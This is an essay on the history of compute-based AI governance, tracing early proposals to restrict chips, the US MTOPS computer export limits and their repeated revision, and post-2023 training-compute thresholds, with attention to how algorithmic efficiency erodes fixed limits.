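People proposed controlling AI through its hardware at least fifteen years before the first legal compute thresholds appeared in 2023. Several of them saw that better software could undermine such controls, and one explained the problem two years before OpenAI measured it. But they wanted to restrict chips or track who had them, and those controls fail in a different way from a legal threshold that goes out of date.

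### Holding back the chips

Berglas made an early and drastic proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008, revised 2012). He feared that a program as good at programming as people are would keep improving itself until it could dominate the world. He wanted governments to ban the production of faster chips to deprive any such program of computing power.

His reasons resemble the modern case for compute governance. He argued that nobody can stop knowledge of software from spreading, and that a small team of clever programmers anywhere might complete the remaining work. Making chips, by contrast, takes huge investment, specialists in many fields and extremely precise machinery. He compared chips to plutonium and enriched uranium, which governments control because a bomb is fairly easy to build once someone has enough of either.

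Ideally, Berglas would have gone further than a freeze by making new processors weaker and destroying existing ones. He suggested that a processor running at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory would be enough for nearly everything useful except games with elaborate graphics. Such a computer would be about as powerful as a 1990 desktop and a thousand times weaker than the computers of his day.

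Much of his own argument counts against this plan. He believed that a lack of hardware rarely held AI back and that the real obstacle was not knowing how to write the software. He estimated that the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence might come to only 0.01 megabytes, and concluded that a few clever insights could solve the problem suddenly. If he was right, a ban on faster chips would restrict something AI researchers already had enough of. The genetic estimate is weak evidence about computing needs, though, because a short program can take an enormous number of operations to run.

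Berglas also admitted that computers might already be powerful enough, especially supercomputers or botnets (networks of hijacked machines). He based this on speech recognition, which desktop computers could do almost as well as people. The brain regions that understand speech take up well over 0.01% of the brain's volume, so he estimated that a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop would probably match a whole brain. This estimate depends on the algorithms of the time. If a better program recognised speech with a tenth of the computing, then by the same reasoning a machine 1,000 times faster than a desktop would be enough.

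Berglas claimed only that his plan might delay disaster by "a few decades or centuries". By his figures, matching a brain would take 10,000 desktops, or ten million permitted machines, each 1,000 times weaker than a desktop. If the computing needed then halved every 16 months, as it did for training image classifiers, a single permitted machine would be enough after roughly 31 years, and a network of 10,000 after 13. If it fell threefold a year, those times would shrink to 15 years and six. A delay of decades is therefore possible on favourable assumptions, but a delay of centuries would require far slower software progress than anyone has measured in AI. He later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

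The pseudonymous writer Gwern took up the idea in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from around 2012 that was later revised many times. Gwern compared two ways to build machines as intelligent as people. One is to copy a human brain in software, which would take between 10^18 and 10^43 operations a second, depending on how much detail the copy needs. The other is to write an intelligent program from scratch, which might need as much computing as a brain copy, or far less if there are efficient algorithms that evolution never found.

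Slower progress in chips would therefore make it more likely that a program written from scratch arrives before brain copies do. Gwern suggested that a government might want this, because many people considered brain copies untrustworthy and dangerous. For a government that wanted to delay every kind of advanced AI, it would be a drawback, because controlling chips would hold back brain copies, which depend on hardware, but would not stop programs written from scratch, which depend on ideas.

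This worry is about which kind of AI gets built under a restriction. Lowering a threshold can keep it from going out of date, but doesn't address this problem. The two routes have turned out to be less separate than Gwern assumed, since today's leading systems are new programs that also need enormous amounts of computing. But the general point still applies to methods that need little compute, because limits on compute make them more attractive.

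Most of the essay is about whether a government could slow chip-making at all. Fewer than 14 companies make most of the world's chips, and the cost of a chip factory rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. In December 2010, a voltage drop of less than a tenth of a second at one Toshiba memory factory cut the company's output for the quarter by 20% and world production of that type of memory by 7.5%. After floods in Thailand in 2011 hit factories that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, Gwern estimated that prices had gone back two years. Prices didn't return to the old trend afterwards.

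These cases show how fragile hardware progress can be, but they have no equivalent in software, because a flood can't remove an algorithm that thousands of people have already downloaded. Gwern thought that a coalition of governments could slow chip-making but terrorists could not, and he declined to argue that anyone should. More expensive processors would slow economic growth and hurt the developing world most, and a policy that did this much harm would need a very strong case.

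### Hwang's warning in 2018

Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* in March 2018. He complained that reports on AI policy mentioned computing power only to say that its growth had made recent breakthroughs possible. A 2016 White House report, for example, listed more powerful computers as one of three causes of progress and said little more about them. Hwang wanted policymakers to look at who makes chips, who can get them and what kinds of AI the chips suit.

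He concluded that hardware offers "one tangible point of control". Its production is more centralised and easier to monitor than that of software and data, and rules on it are harder to evade. He expected governments to use export controls and trade policy, to subsidise domestic chip-making, and perhaps to set standards for the chips that run finished AI products. None of these measures limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model.

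Hwang warned that this advantage "may not be permanent". He cited two lines of research that might reduce the need for computing power. One-shot learning aims to let a system learn from very few examples. Transfer learning lets a system apply what it has learned in one field to another, so it doesn't have to start from scratch each time.

Hwang also suggested that dependence on AI chips, and worry about their availability, might lead people to invest more in such methods and make faster progress on them. An export ban could then speed up the research that makes the ban less effective. If Hwang is right, the pace of algorithmic progress depends partly on the law, whereas the efficiency objection usually treats it as independent. A regulator who projects the past rate forward will then underestimate how quickly a strict limit becomes less effective.

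Hwang did not estimate the size of this effect, which would be hard to measure. A shortage of chips gives researchers a stronger reason to save compute, but it also leaves them less compute for experiments. Barnett's later study of 36 innovations suggests that this loss would often hinder them only slightly, because many innovations need very little compute to develop. The incentive to save compute also applies mostly to people the restriction affects. A leading company with plenty of chips already has a commercial reason to use them efficiently, because every saving lets it train a better model.

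His two examples are less convincing than the warning itself. Both are mainly about data, and a system that learns from less data doesn't necessarily need less computation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up new tasks from a handful of examples, but only after a very large training run. This saved compute for people who used the finished model, but anyone who wanted to build another one still had to train it, so this kind of one-shot learning doesn't undermine a rule about training compute.

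Hwang knew that research could also increase the demand for computing power. An earlier part of his paper describes three techniques that use more computing to make up for a shortage of data or expertise. A robot can practise in a simulation, which avoids the cost of collecting data in the real world. A program can play against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master Go, chess and shogi without records of human games. Architecture search, which he called meta-learning, uses computing in place of an engineer's expertise. He expected these methods to favour companies such as Google and Facebook, which already had a lot of computing power.

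The last of these, automated design, shows how hard it was in 2018 to tell whether compute requirements would rise or fall. Hwang reasonably treated it as a reason computing would matter more, since the search itself takes a great deal of computing. A year later, the same technique helped produce EfficientNet, the record-holder in OpenAI's experiment, and nobody who copied the design had to repeat the search.

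On balance, he thought that effective systems would still need significant computing power and that the new methods might matter only in certain fields. He said any policy for such a fast-moving technology has to allow for a "future rewrite of our existing assumptions", but didn't say who should revise those assumptions, how often, or on what evidence.

Hwang also suggested that control over hardware might become more important with time, because much of the effort to govern AI went into principles and professional norms, which become harder to enforce as more people are able to use the technology. Hardware can fill that gap if the number of users grows because software is free to copy, since the newcomers still need chips and a government can still watch the supply. But if the number grows because training takes less computing, the newcomers need fewer chips, and control over hardware weakens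 at the same time as norms become harder to enforce.

### More computing, more rules

By 2021, writers had begun to discuss rules that depend on how much computing power someone has. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) listed possible projects for junior researchers, suggested by people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In the post introducing the list, Anderljung and Carlier made no strong claims for any of the questions and explained that each idea represented only its author's view.

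Markus Anderljung wrote the part on compute. He considered compute a very promising way to govern AI because powerful systems would probably need massive amounts of it, "especially if the scaling hypothesis proves correct". The scaling hypothesis is the idea that much greater ability will come mainly from training larger networks with more compute. He also gave the familiar reasons about data centres and chip-makers.

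The closest proposal to a compute threshold is "sliding scale regulation", which Anderljung attributes to unpublished work by Shahar Avin. The more compute an actor has access to, the more rules, controls and checks would apply. Anyone with a large amount would have to report what they used it for. False reports would be illegal, and a regulator could carry out spot checks. Separately, Anderljung mentions that cloud companies might learn to identify their customers and work out how much compute each has, and could then cap it.

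These proposals, including Avin's scale, would count the computing that actors can obtain, whether or not they use it to train a model. Today's thresholds, such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP line, count the operations used to train a particular model. Under Avin's scale, a weather service with a large supercomputer would have to report, while a developer might avoid the higher steps by renting from several suppliers, unless someone added up the total. The advantage is that the regulator would know about the capacity before a training run starts.

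A sliding scale would also work better than a single threshold as algorithms become more efficient. If new duties began at each tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for some capability would move a developer working on it down one step, to lighter duties, but not outside the rules altogether. (The list doesn't give Avin's actual steps, if he chose any.) With a single threshold, the same fall could take the developer from full supervision to none. A capability would slip one step every 4.4 years at OpenAI's 16-month rate, or about every two years at threefold a year. A regulator would have more time to notice the problem, but would still have to move the scale eventually.

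A cap on each customer has no such protection, and it weakens as algorithms improve, just as a ban on large training runs does. The compute part of Anderljung and Carlier's list doesn't mention algorithmic efficiency, though OpenAI had published its measurement a year earlier. The omission is surprising because Anderljung evidently knew the argument, having co-written the 2020 paper on data efficiency that described how such gains spread a capability to more people. But the argument was not yet a standard part of the discussion about compute.

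Anderljung acknowledged that good compute governance would probably not be enough in a world where small amounts of compute can do a lot of harm, where people can spread computing over many places without leaving a trace, or where most of the harm comes from governments that make their own chips. In the first two cases, dangerous training is too small to detect. He presents these cases as conditions that might or might not hold, whereas efficiency gains make them a matter of time.

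Anderljung gave the example of Parler, a social network that Amazon stopped hosting in early 2021 after people had used it to organise the storming of the US Capitol. Parler found another host within about a month, and Anderljung thought it could have moved much faster with more money and expertise. An AI developer turned away by a big cloud company would have had fewer alternatives, because a large training run needs far more computing than a website. But each efficiency gain increases the number of suppliers large enough to host the run, including those with looser rules. Anderljung expected flight to other suppliers to be a large problem and saw it as a reason for international coordination.

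Much of the compute discussion at the time was about giving more people access. Anderljung cites several works, including a 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, that argued for publicly funded computing for academics, partly so that they could examine what companies' laboratories were doing. OpenAI had asked for the same thing. Anderljung wondered why governments should give researchers computing rather than money to spend as they chose. Possible reasons were that buying in bulk might be cheaper, or that researchers might underestimate how much computing matters. But academics are also rewarded for citations, and a very large training run may be a poor way to earn them.

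According to Anderljung, researchers had explored China's access to advanced chips in far more detail than any other topic. He summarised work at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, as arguing that China couldn't make the most advanced chips itself, that the United States and its allies should keep it that way by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment, and that they should use the resulting power to monitor or restrict certain uses. He thought they should use that power sparingly at first, because heavy restrictions would push China to build its own industry.

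Anderljung expected people who lose access to chips to make their own, which is a hardware version of Hwang's warning that they would find methods that need fewer chips. New training methods are cheaper and quicker to try because they don't require a factory.

### When ordinary processors are enough

Other research suggested that algorithms might change which chips matter. In 2019, Anshumali Shrivastava's research group reported that it could train one kind of neural network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary 44-core processor than on a V100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. With help from Intel researchers, the group later increased the advantage to as much as sevenfold.

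The method works because a given input strongly activates only a small share of a network's units. AI chips are good at doing the same simple calculation for every unit at once, including the many whose results make no difference. Shrivastava's group used locality-sensitive hashing, a technique from search engines and databases, to guess which units would respond, then calculated and updated only those. This takes far fewer operations, but their irregular pattern suits ordinary processors better than AI chips.

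If this worked for AI in general, it would cause trouble for any policy aimed at specialised chips. Such policies are practical only because those chips are rare, whereas ordinary processors are everywhere and have a large second-hand market. A limit on the number of operations used in training would still apply in principle on any chip, but inspectors would find it much harder to locate the training run.

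There were good reasons to doubt that it would. The method works only on networks in which few units respond at a time, and not all designs are like that. Its best results came from sorting items into a very large number of categories, and nobody had shown that it worked on the largest training runs. It also hadn't been widely adopted, whereas the Transformer spread to almost every part of AI within about three years. Developers of leading models still use specialised chips. The episode is useful mainly because it shows that an efficiency gain can weaken a chip control even when it barely changes the total compute used by the leading developers.

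### Efficiency as part of the compute supply

Lennart Heim, who later worked on several of the main papers about compute thresholds, entered the field in 2021 with *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of four forum posts, the third of which deals with governance. He described the series as exploratory, the result of about 300 hours of work in a research programme at Stanford.

Heim repeated the case for treating compute as governable. He added that the people he had talked to disagreed even about what to aim for in most parts of AI governance, but had more of a consensus on compute, which was to restrict and regulate access for "less cautious actors". They didn't agree on particular policies. He also thought it fairly likely that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly in the coming decades and might classify it legally as a weapon.

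Unlike Anderljung's account of compute, the one in *Transformative AI and Compute* includes algorithms. It describes the effective compute available for AI as depending mainly on the price of computing, how much developers spend and how far algorithms have improved. This implies that a limit written in FLOP would need adjusting as algorithms improve, but the governance part proposes no such limit and so doesn't draw that conclusion.

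Heim was more concerned with how little anyone knew about trends in compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency, which only a few papers had studied. Developers rarely published the total compute they used for a model or what it cost, so researchers had to compile their own data. He wanted larger datasets and more experiments on algorithmic efficiency, and suggested that the results could inform compute governance. He also wanted separate figures for hardware progress and growth in spending, since a trend driven by spending eventually reaches the limit of what anyone can pay.

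Heim had predicted that publicly funded AI groups would have to spend much more of their money on computing, as physicists do on their equipment, or fall behind the companies. Answering a question about research budgets in the comments, he wrote that he would change his mind if he saw more evidence that algorithmic innovation was "a stronger or the significant driver" of progress. Better algorithms could make the extra spending unnecessary. His condition applied to that prediction, not to compute governance as a whole. It would also be a poor test for a compute threshold, because the share of past progress that came from algorithms doesn't show how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

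### No number for a training run

None of these writers proposed an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer would take on legal duties, so none proposed a way to adjust one. Berglas gave numbers, but they limited the speed and memory of a single computer. Avin's sliding scale is closer, since duties grow with compute, but Anderljung and Carlier's summary of it includes no figures and no procedure for changing the scale.

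This doesn't prove that nobody had the idea before 2023. Avin's proposal was unpublished, and Anderljung also refers readers to forthcoming work by Miles Brundage. In a small field where people talked and shared drafts, someone may well have suggested a number that was never published, or that appeared in a report few people remember.

There are several likely reasons why training thresholds didn't come up more. In 2021, governments were considering export controls on chips and public funds for academic computing, and neither requires anyone to count the operations used to train a model. The idea that more compute reliably brings more ability was also less settled, and Anderljung made part of his case conditional on it. Developers also rarely published their training compute, as Heim complained, so a regulator would have had little basis for choosing a threshold and no routine way to check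 who had crossed it.

The focus on chips also explains which part of the efficiency objection these writers noticed. Anyone who wants to control access to hardware has reason to worry that people might come to need less of it, and Hwang and Anderljung raised this problem in general terms. The more familiar objection, that a fixed FLOP threshold soon stops matching the capability it was meant to mark, makes sense only once someone has suggested a threshold. Heim had the concept needed to state this objection, but no one had yet suggested a threshold it could apply to.

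These writers deserve credit for seeing the problem, but they didn't foresee how fast algorithms would improve. Hwang wrote two years before anyone had measured the rate of improvement for image classifiers. Anderljung and Heim wrote a year after that measurement, but neither calculated how long a given control would last. Critics who say that governance writers overlooked algorithmic progress are therefore wrong about Hwang and Heim, though they have a point about the missing calculation.

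### What the remedies would have achieved

Hwang's remedy, a policy that people can revise, was the most directly useful for a later threshold, but its value depends on details he left open, above all the timing. If a legislature had set a training threshold in March 2018 and reviewed it after five years, the compute needed for a fixed capability would by then have fallen about 13-fold if it halved every 16 months, as OpenAI estimated, or 243-fold if it fell threefold a year. Hwang's proposal would also allow annual reviews, which would have kept the threshold from falling more than about a factor of three behind, even at the faster rate.

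Tracking efficiency would have shown reviewers how far to move the threshold. Heim asked for this, and OpenAI had built a public table for it, but nobody kept the table up to date. At the end of 2022, the best statistical estimate of how long it took for the compute needed for image classification to halve still ranged from four months to two years. Better tracking would have narrowed that range, but it required developers to disclose their training compute, which few had a reason to do voluntarily. A crude threshold with a reporting duty could have come first, because it would have supplied the missing data for the largest models and so improved the evidence needed to adjust it.

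Further research was the most common recommendation, as one would expect from a list of research ideas and a series written to explore a new field. The research took few resources and was done, partly by Heim. But research doesn't protect anyone while a policy is in force, and in 2021 no government had a compute policy for AI models that could use the results.

The remaining option was to rely on other points of control as well. Anderljung suggested learning from companies that make DNA to order and from banks, which have to know who their customers are. He also listed an idea from Toby Shevlane, who was studying how developers can let people use a model without giving them the software. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which customers used through the company's servers. This control still works when a similar model becomes cheap to train, as long as the developer keeps the original private and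 nobody else builds and releases an equivalent. Efficiency gains make it easier each year for someone else to do so, so access controls can delay the spread of a capability for longer than a compute threshold alone, but they can't stop it.

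## Computer export limits that had to be revised

Long before compute thresholds for AI existed, the United States had a numerical limit on computer exports that it could not keep up to date. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China. The limit rose from 195 units in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002, and governments then abandoned the unit. These changes happened mostly because machines became faster and cheaper, and much less because algorithms improved.

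### What the rules restricted

Fast computers that forecast the weather can also help design nuclear weapons or detect submarines, so during the Cold War the United States and its allies kept them from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States made a separate agreement with Japan, the other main manufacturer. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that the two governments at first controlled about ten of the fastest models by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

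Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly the speed of its processors and the length of the numbers they handled. They could rate almost any design the same way without running a program. MTOPS measures speed, so it corresponds to a modern chip's FLOP per second, not to the FLOP used in a training run. A slow machine can often do the same calculation as a fast one if it runs longer, but many military tasks have deadlines. Goodman and colleagues give the example of code-breakers who need to find a key within 24 hours, after which it is worth less.

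*Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes the limits the US government applied to computer exports from January 1996, which sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For Tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, they needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, which included Russia, China, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers and anyone suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya, could buy almost no computers.

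### From 195 to 190,000

The 1991 limit lasted less than three years. By 1993, it had begun to apply to workstations, engineers' powerful desktop computers, as Johnston (1998) describes in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. An industry association complained that a customer could swap in a board with faster processors, as with "a Lego set", and turn a workstation into a supercomputer. The Clinton administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but settled on 1,500 after talks with Japan. That limit took effect in February 1994, and the four tiers replaced it two years later.

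The later increases appear in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and in *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), Senate testimony by GAO's Harold Johnson. All figures are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Tier 3, military buyers | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 20,000 |
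| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Merged with Tier 1 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Merged with Tier 1 |

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. It did not change for almost four years, and the whole increase came in the last 30 months. The average happens to match OpenAI's rate for image classifiers, but that rate measures how quickly the compute needed to train them to a given performance fell.

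New products largely determined how far the limit rose each time. In August 2000 the government expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

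### A method for setting the limit

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining between industry and government with a method that others could check and repeat. Their method starts from three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers.
2. Countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military means to work on those problems.
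3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them.

If either of the first two is false, a limit has no purpose. If the third is false, nobody can enforce it.

The lower bound for a limit is the speed of the fastest machine that governments can no longer control or that a country of concern already has. Goodman and colleagues judged controllability by a machine's size, age and price, how many had been sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily buyers could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics, for example, had sold several thousand machines to which customers could add processors. The researchers estimated that a successful model escaped control about two years after its release, when a second-hand market had developed. On this basis, the lower bound was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and they expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end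 of the decade.

The upper bound is the lowest requirement among the dangerous applications that still lies above the lower bound. To find it, the researchers asked people who worked on each application to name the smallest machine that would do the job, then looked up its rating. They found a group of research and design tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. A limit between roughly 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore have met all three premises in 1995.

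Both bounds change over time, so the study recommended reviewing the limits at least once a year. The government had previously tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became hard to ignore.

When the lower bound passes an application's requirement, export controls can no longer deny anyone the computing power for that application. The upper bound then moves to the next application on the list, in this case from 7,000 to 10,000 MTOPS. A government that raises its limit at this point accepts that it has lost control of the first application. The limit loses its purpose only when no important application is left above the lower bound. That may never happen, because faster computers also make new applications possible.

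By 1995, a large share of military applications had already fallen below the lower bound, including basic nuclear weapon design and much code-breaking, which were the original reasons for the controls. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find an extremely important application that a country of concern would be likely to pursue and that depended on machines governments could still control.

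### Better algorithms in the Stanford work

In the 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues write that the computing needed for a given problem tends to fall as algorithms, models and system software improve, and that a breakthrough matters most when it affects an application that sets the upper bound. They also mention a common claim that scientists with poor hardware invent better algorithms to compensate, and accept that this may be true in some cases. Hwang made a similar point about AI chips in 2018.

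However, the study gives no rate for this decline. It treats applications and methods as changing more slowly than hardware, and suggests that they may need review less often. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, released a summary of the 1998 study to the press. The summary lists faster processors, better connections between them, easier upgrades and networking, but not algorithms.

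Even slow algorithmic progress can make a considerable difference in this framework, because it lowers the upper bound while hardware raises the lower one. If both trends are steady, the time until they meet is

t = log2(U/L) ÷ (1/H + 1/D)

where U is the computing an application needs, L is the lower bound, H is the time in which the lower bound doubles, and D is the time in which better algorithms halve the requirement. Take an application that needs 10,000 MTOPS and a lower bound of 4,200. The study's forecast for the end of the decade implies that H is about 28 months. Without algorithmic progress, the lower bound reaches the application after 35 months. If D is two to four years, the range that Grace's records of older software suggest, it takes only 16 to 22 months.

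The same formula applies to the worry that dangerous AI training will become too small to detect. Here U is the training compute that a dangerous capability needs, and L is the largest training run someone could carry out on unmonitored chips. The Stanford researchers therefore described a problem with the same structure in 1995, though they were writing about sonar and aircraft design and did not measure D.

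### Higher limits with little justification

GAO repeatedly criticised how the government applied the method. It found that the 1995 study offered no empirical evidence that machines below its lower bound were uncontrollable. The study gave only vague criteria, for example that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units, and it didn't estimate what better enforcement would cost. The researchers had about three months for the project, which may explain some of these gaps.

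Officials also followed the study selectively. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was at the top of the study's recommended range. But the military limit of 2,000 was well below the level judged enforceable in the study, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

GAO also doubted that the computers were as freely available as the government believed. It found that Russia, China and other Tier 3 countries could not easily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Johnson later agreed that faster machines were becoming more available, but noted that most of the supply was American and that the United States did not generally control exports of processors and other components. US policy had therefore partly caused the spread of computing power that justified each increase. Johnson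 also pointed out that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

More seriously, GAO found that the government had set the upper bound without a threat analysis when it raised the limits in 1996. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how countries of concern could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, but officials did not use it in the decision. The department did not finish a study of this until June 1998, when it concluded that such computers could help China's nuclear programme the most.

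In February 2000, Johnson told the Senate that the government had still not stated how countries of concern could benefit from computers at each level. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Military buyers in Russia and China could already import computers of that speed without a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's justification for the 28,000 limit covered only 22 of 172 known military applications at or below that speed. Forty-seven of the 172 ran at 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS, the range the government was releasing for civilian buyers.

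Congress had tried to force a better analysis. In 1997 it emerged that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military research institute. That November, Congress passed a law that required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and an objection meant that the exporter needed a licence. (McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the law as partly a response to the Cox Committee's report on technology transfers to China, but the House created that committee only in 1998.)

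To raise the notification level, the President had to send Congress a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security, then wait six months. An increase to 12,500 MTOPS, announced in February 2000, took effect in August. That month he proposed a further increase to 28,000, which took effect in February 2001. By then the government had announced that exporters would need a licence only above 85,000. The delay gave Congress time to object, but companies had to report sales of machines the government no longer wanted to license.

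### The measure fails as well

By 2000 the government was reviewing its limits every six months. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2001) explains that the reviews were meant to keep mass-market machines free of controls while officials looked for a better measure than MTOPS. In fiscal year 2000, the department approved 247 licence applications for high-performance computers and denied five.

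More frequent reviews could not fix the flaws in MTOPS, which depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Government, industry and academic experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the official rating by a factor of two, and expected larger differences as designs changed.

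Clustering was an even bigger problem. The rules applied to individual machines, but a buyer could connect many ordinary computers to work on one problem. GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit set in August 2000. One cluster it pictured was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective.

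However, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was less useful than a single machine with that rating. Goodman and colleagues had explained in 1995 that ordinary networks passed data between computers 10 to 100 times less effectively than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters worked well when each computer could do its share of a calculation separately, but often poorly for weather prediction, where the parts depend on each other. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

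A Commerce Department advisory committee examined three alternative measures, but GAO found that none would solve the problem of clusters. Officials also considered restricting the network equipment that connects computers, but much of it was cheap and available from other countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argued that no single measure could work and that the government should drop the hardware controls.

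In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, adopted a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts how many additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers a computer can perform each second, adjusted for the type of processor and expressed in weighted teraflops. The United States replaced MTOPS with it in 2006. The new measure suited scientific computing better, but it still measured hardware speed, so any limit written in it would also go out of date as hardware improved.

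### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

The United States returned to computing limits on 7 October 2022, this time to restrict China's access to AI chips. The Commerce Department's rule applied to chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, scoring 312 × 16 = 4,992 on the first.

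NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. It was still very useful for training AI models. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about data exchange and kept the score of 4,800. It also limited performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by combining many smaller chips, as earlier buyers had clustered ordinary computers.

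This revision tightened the rule, whereas the changes to the MTOPS limits had mostly relaxed them. It was a response to a product designed to stay just within the rule, and had little to do with the spread of old hardware or better algorithms. A computing limit can therefore need revision within a year even if technology has barely changed, because companies know exactly where the limit is and can design products around it.

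### How far the comparison holds

The MTOPS limits, which restricted the speed of machines, are good evidence that a fixed number can become outdated within a few years and that governments may be slow to change it. But they offer little support for the efficiency objection itself. The government raised them mainly because fast machines had become common, whereas algorithmic progress is a reason to lower an AI threshold.

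This difference in direction affects who lobbies for a revision. Computer manufacturers lost sales when a limit was too low, so they lobbied for increases and often got them. If an AI threshold becomes too high, the companies it leaves out have no reason to complain. Lowering it would bring more developers under the rules, and many of them would probably object. An annual review would therefore be less likely to lower an AI threshold than the export reviews were to raise a limit, unless someone outside the industry had the data and authority to propose a reduction. Some AI laws now include the power to amend a threshold, but that doesn't solve this problem on its own.

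GAO's criticism applies more directly to AI. When the government set the limits, it did the fairly easy work of checking which computers people could buy, but largely neglected what other countries could do with them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by raising a threshold because many companies now exceed it, without testing whether models of that size are dangerous.

Writers on AI governance seem to have made little use of this history before 2023. Hwang, Anderljung and Heim all discussed export controls on chips, but none of them appears to have cited the MTOPS limits as evidence of how a computing threshold becomes outdated. Goodman and colleagues had drawn some of the lessons by 1995, when they recommended annual reviews and warned that better algorithms would reduce the computing an application needs.

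## How thresholds written since 2023 have fared

The first prominent calls for a legal limit on training compute already included a plan to lower it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded in *Time* to an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. In his essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he argued for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would put a ceiling on the compute anyone could use and "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms." He did not specify the ceiling or how fast it should fall.

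That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a single international laboratory do all advanced AI research, while member states stopped everyone else from training models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies would enforce the limit by refusing larger jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues quoted OpenAI's 2020 paper on the pace of algorithmic progress and conceded that falling compute requirements might eventually make a compute limit unworkable, so they proposed lowering the limit over time. They also saw that the laboratory could make the problem worse, because its researchers would look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and anyone who learned those methods could apply them to the largest models too.

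Neither proposal explains how to decide how far the ceiling should fall. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in October 2023 would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP three years later if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, or 10^21 if it falls tenfold. One A100 chip could perform 10^21 operations in a little over five weeks at full speed. A falling ceiling can keep up with algorithmic progress in principle, but it soon applies to computers that nobody monitors.

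### Who can change the number

Governments chose higher thresholds and mostly used them to trigger reporting and testing duties rather than a ban. They also gave different people the power to change the thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold | Who can change it | Stated grounds | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | None beyond "as needed" | Revoked in January 2025 with the number unchanged |
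| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | European Commission | Algorithmic improvements, hardware efficiency, the state of the art | Unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | Technology, research and accepted standards | First advice due by January 2027 |
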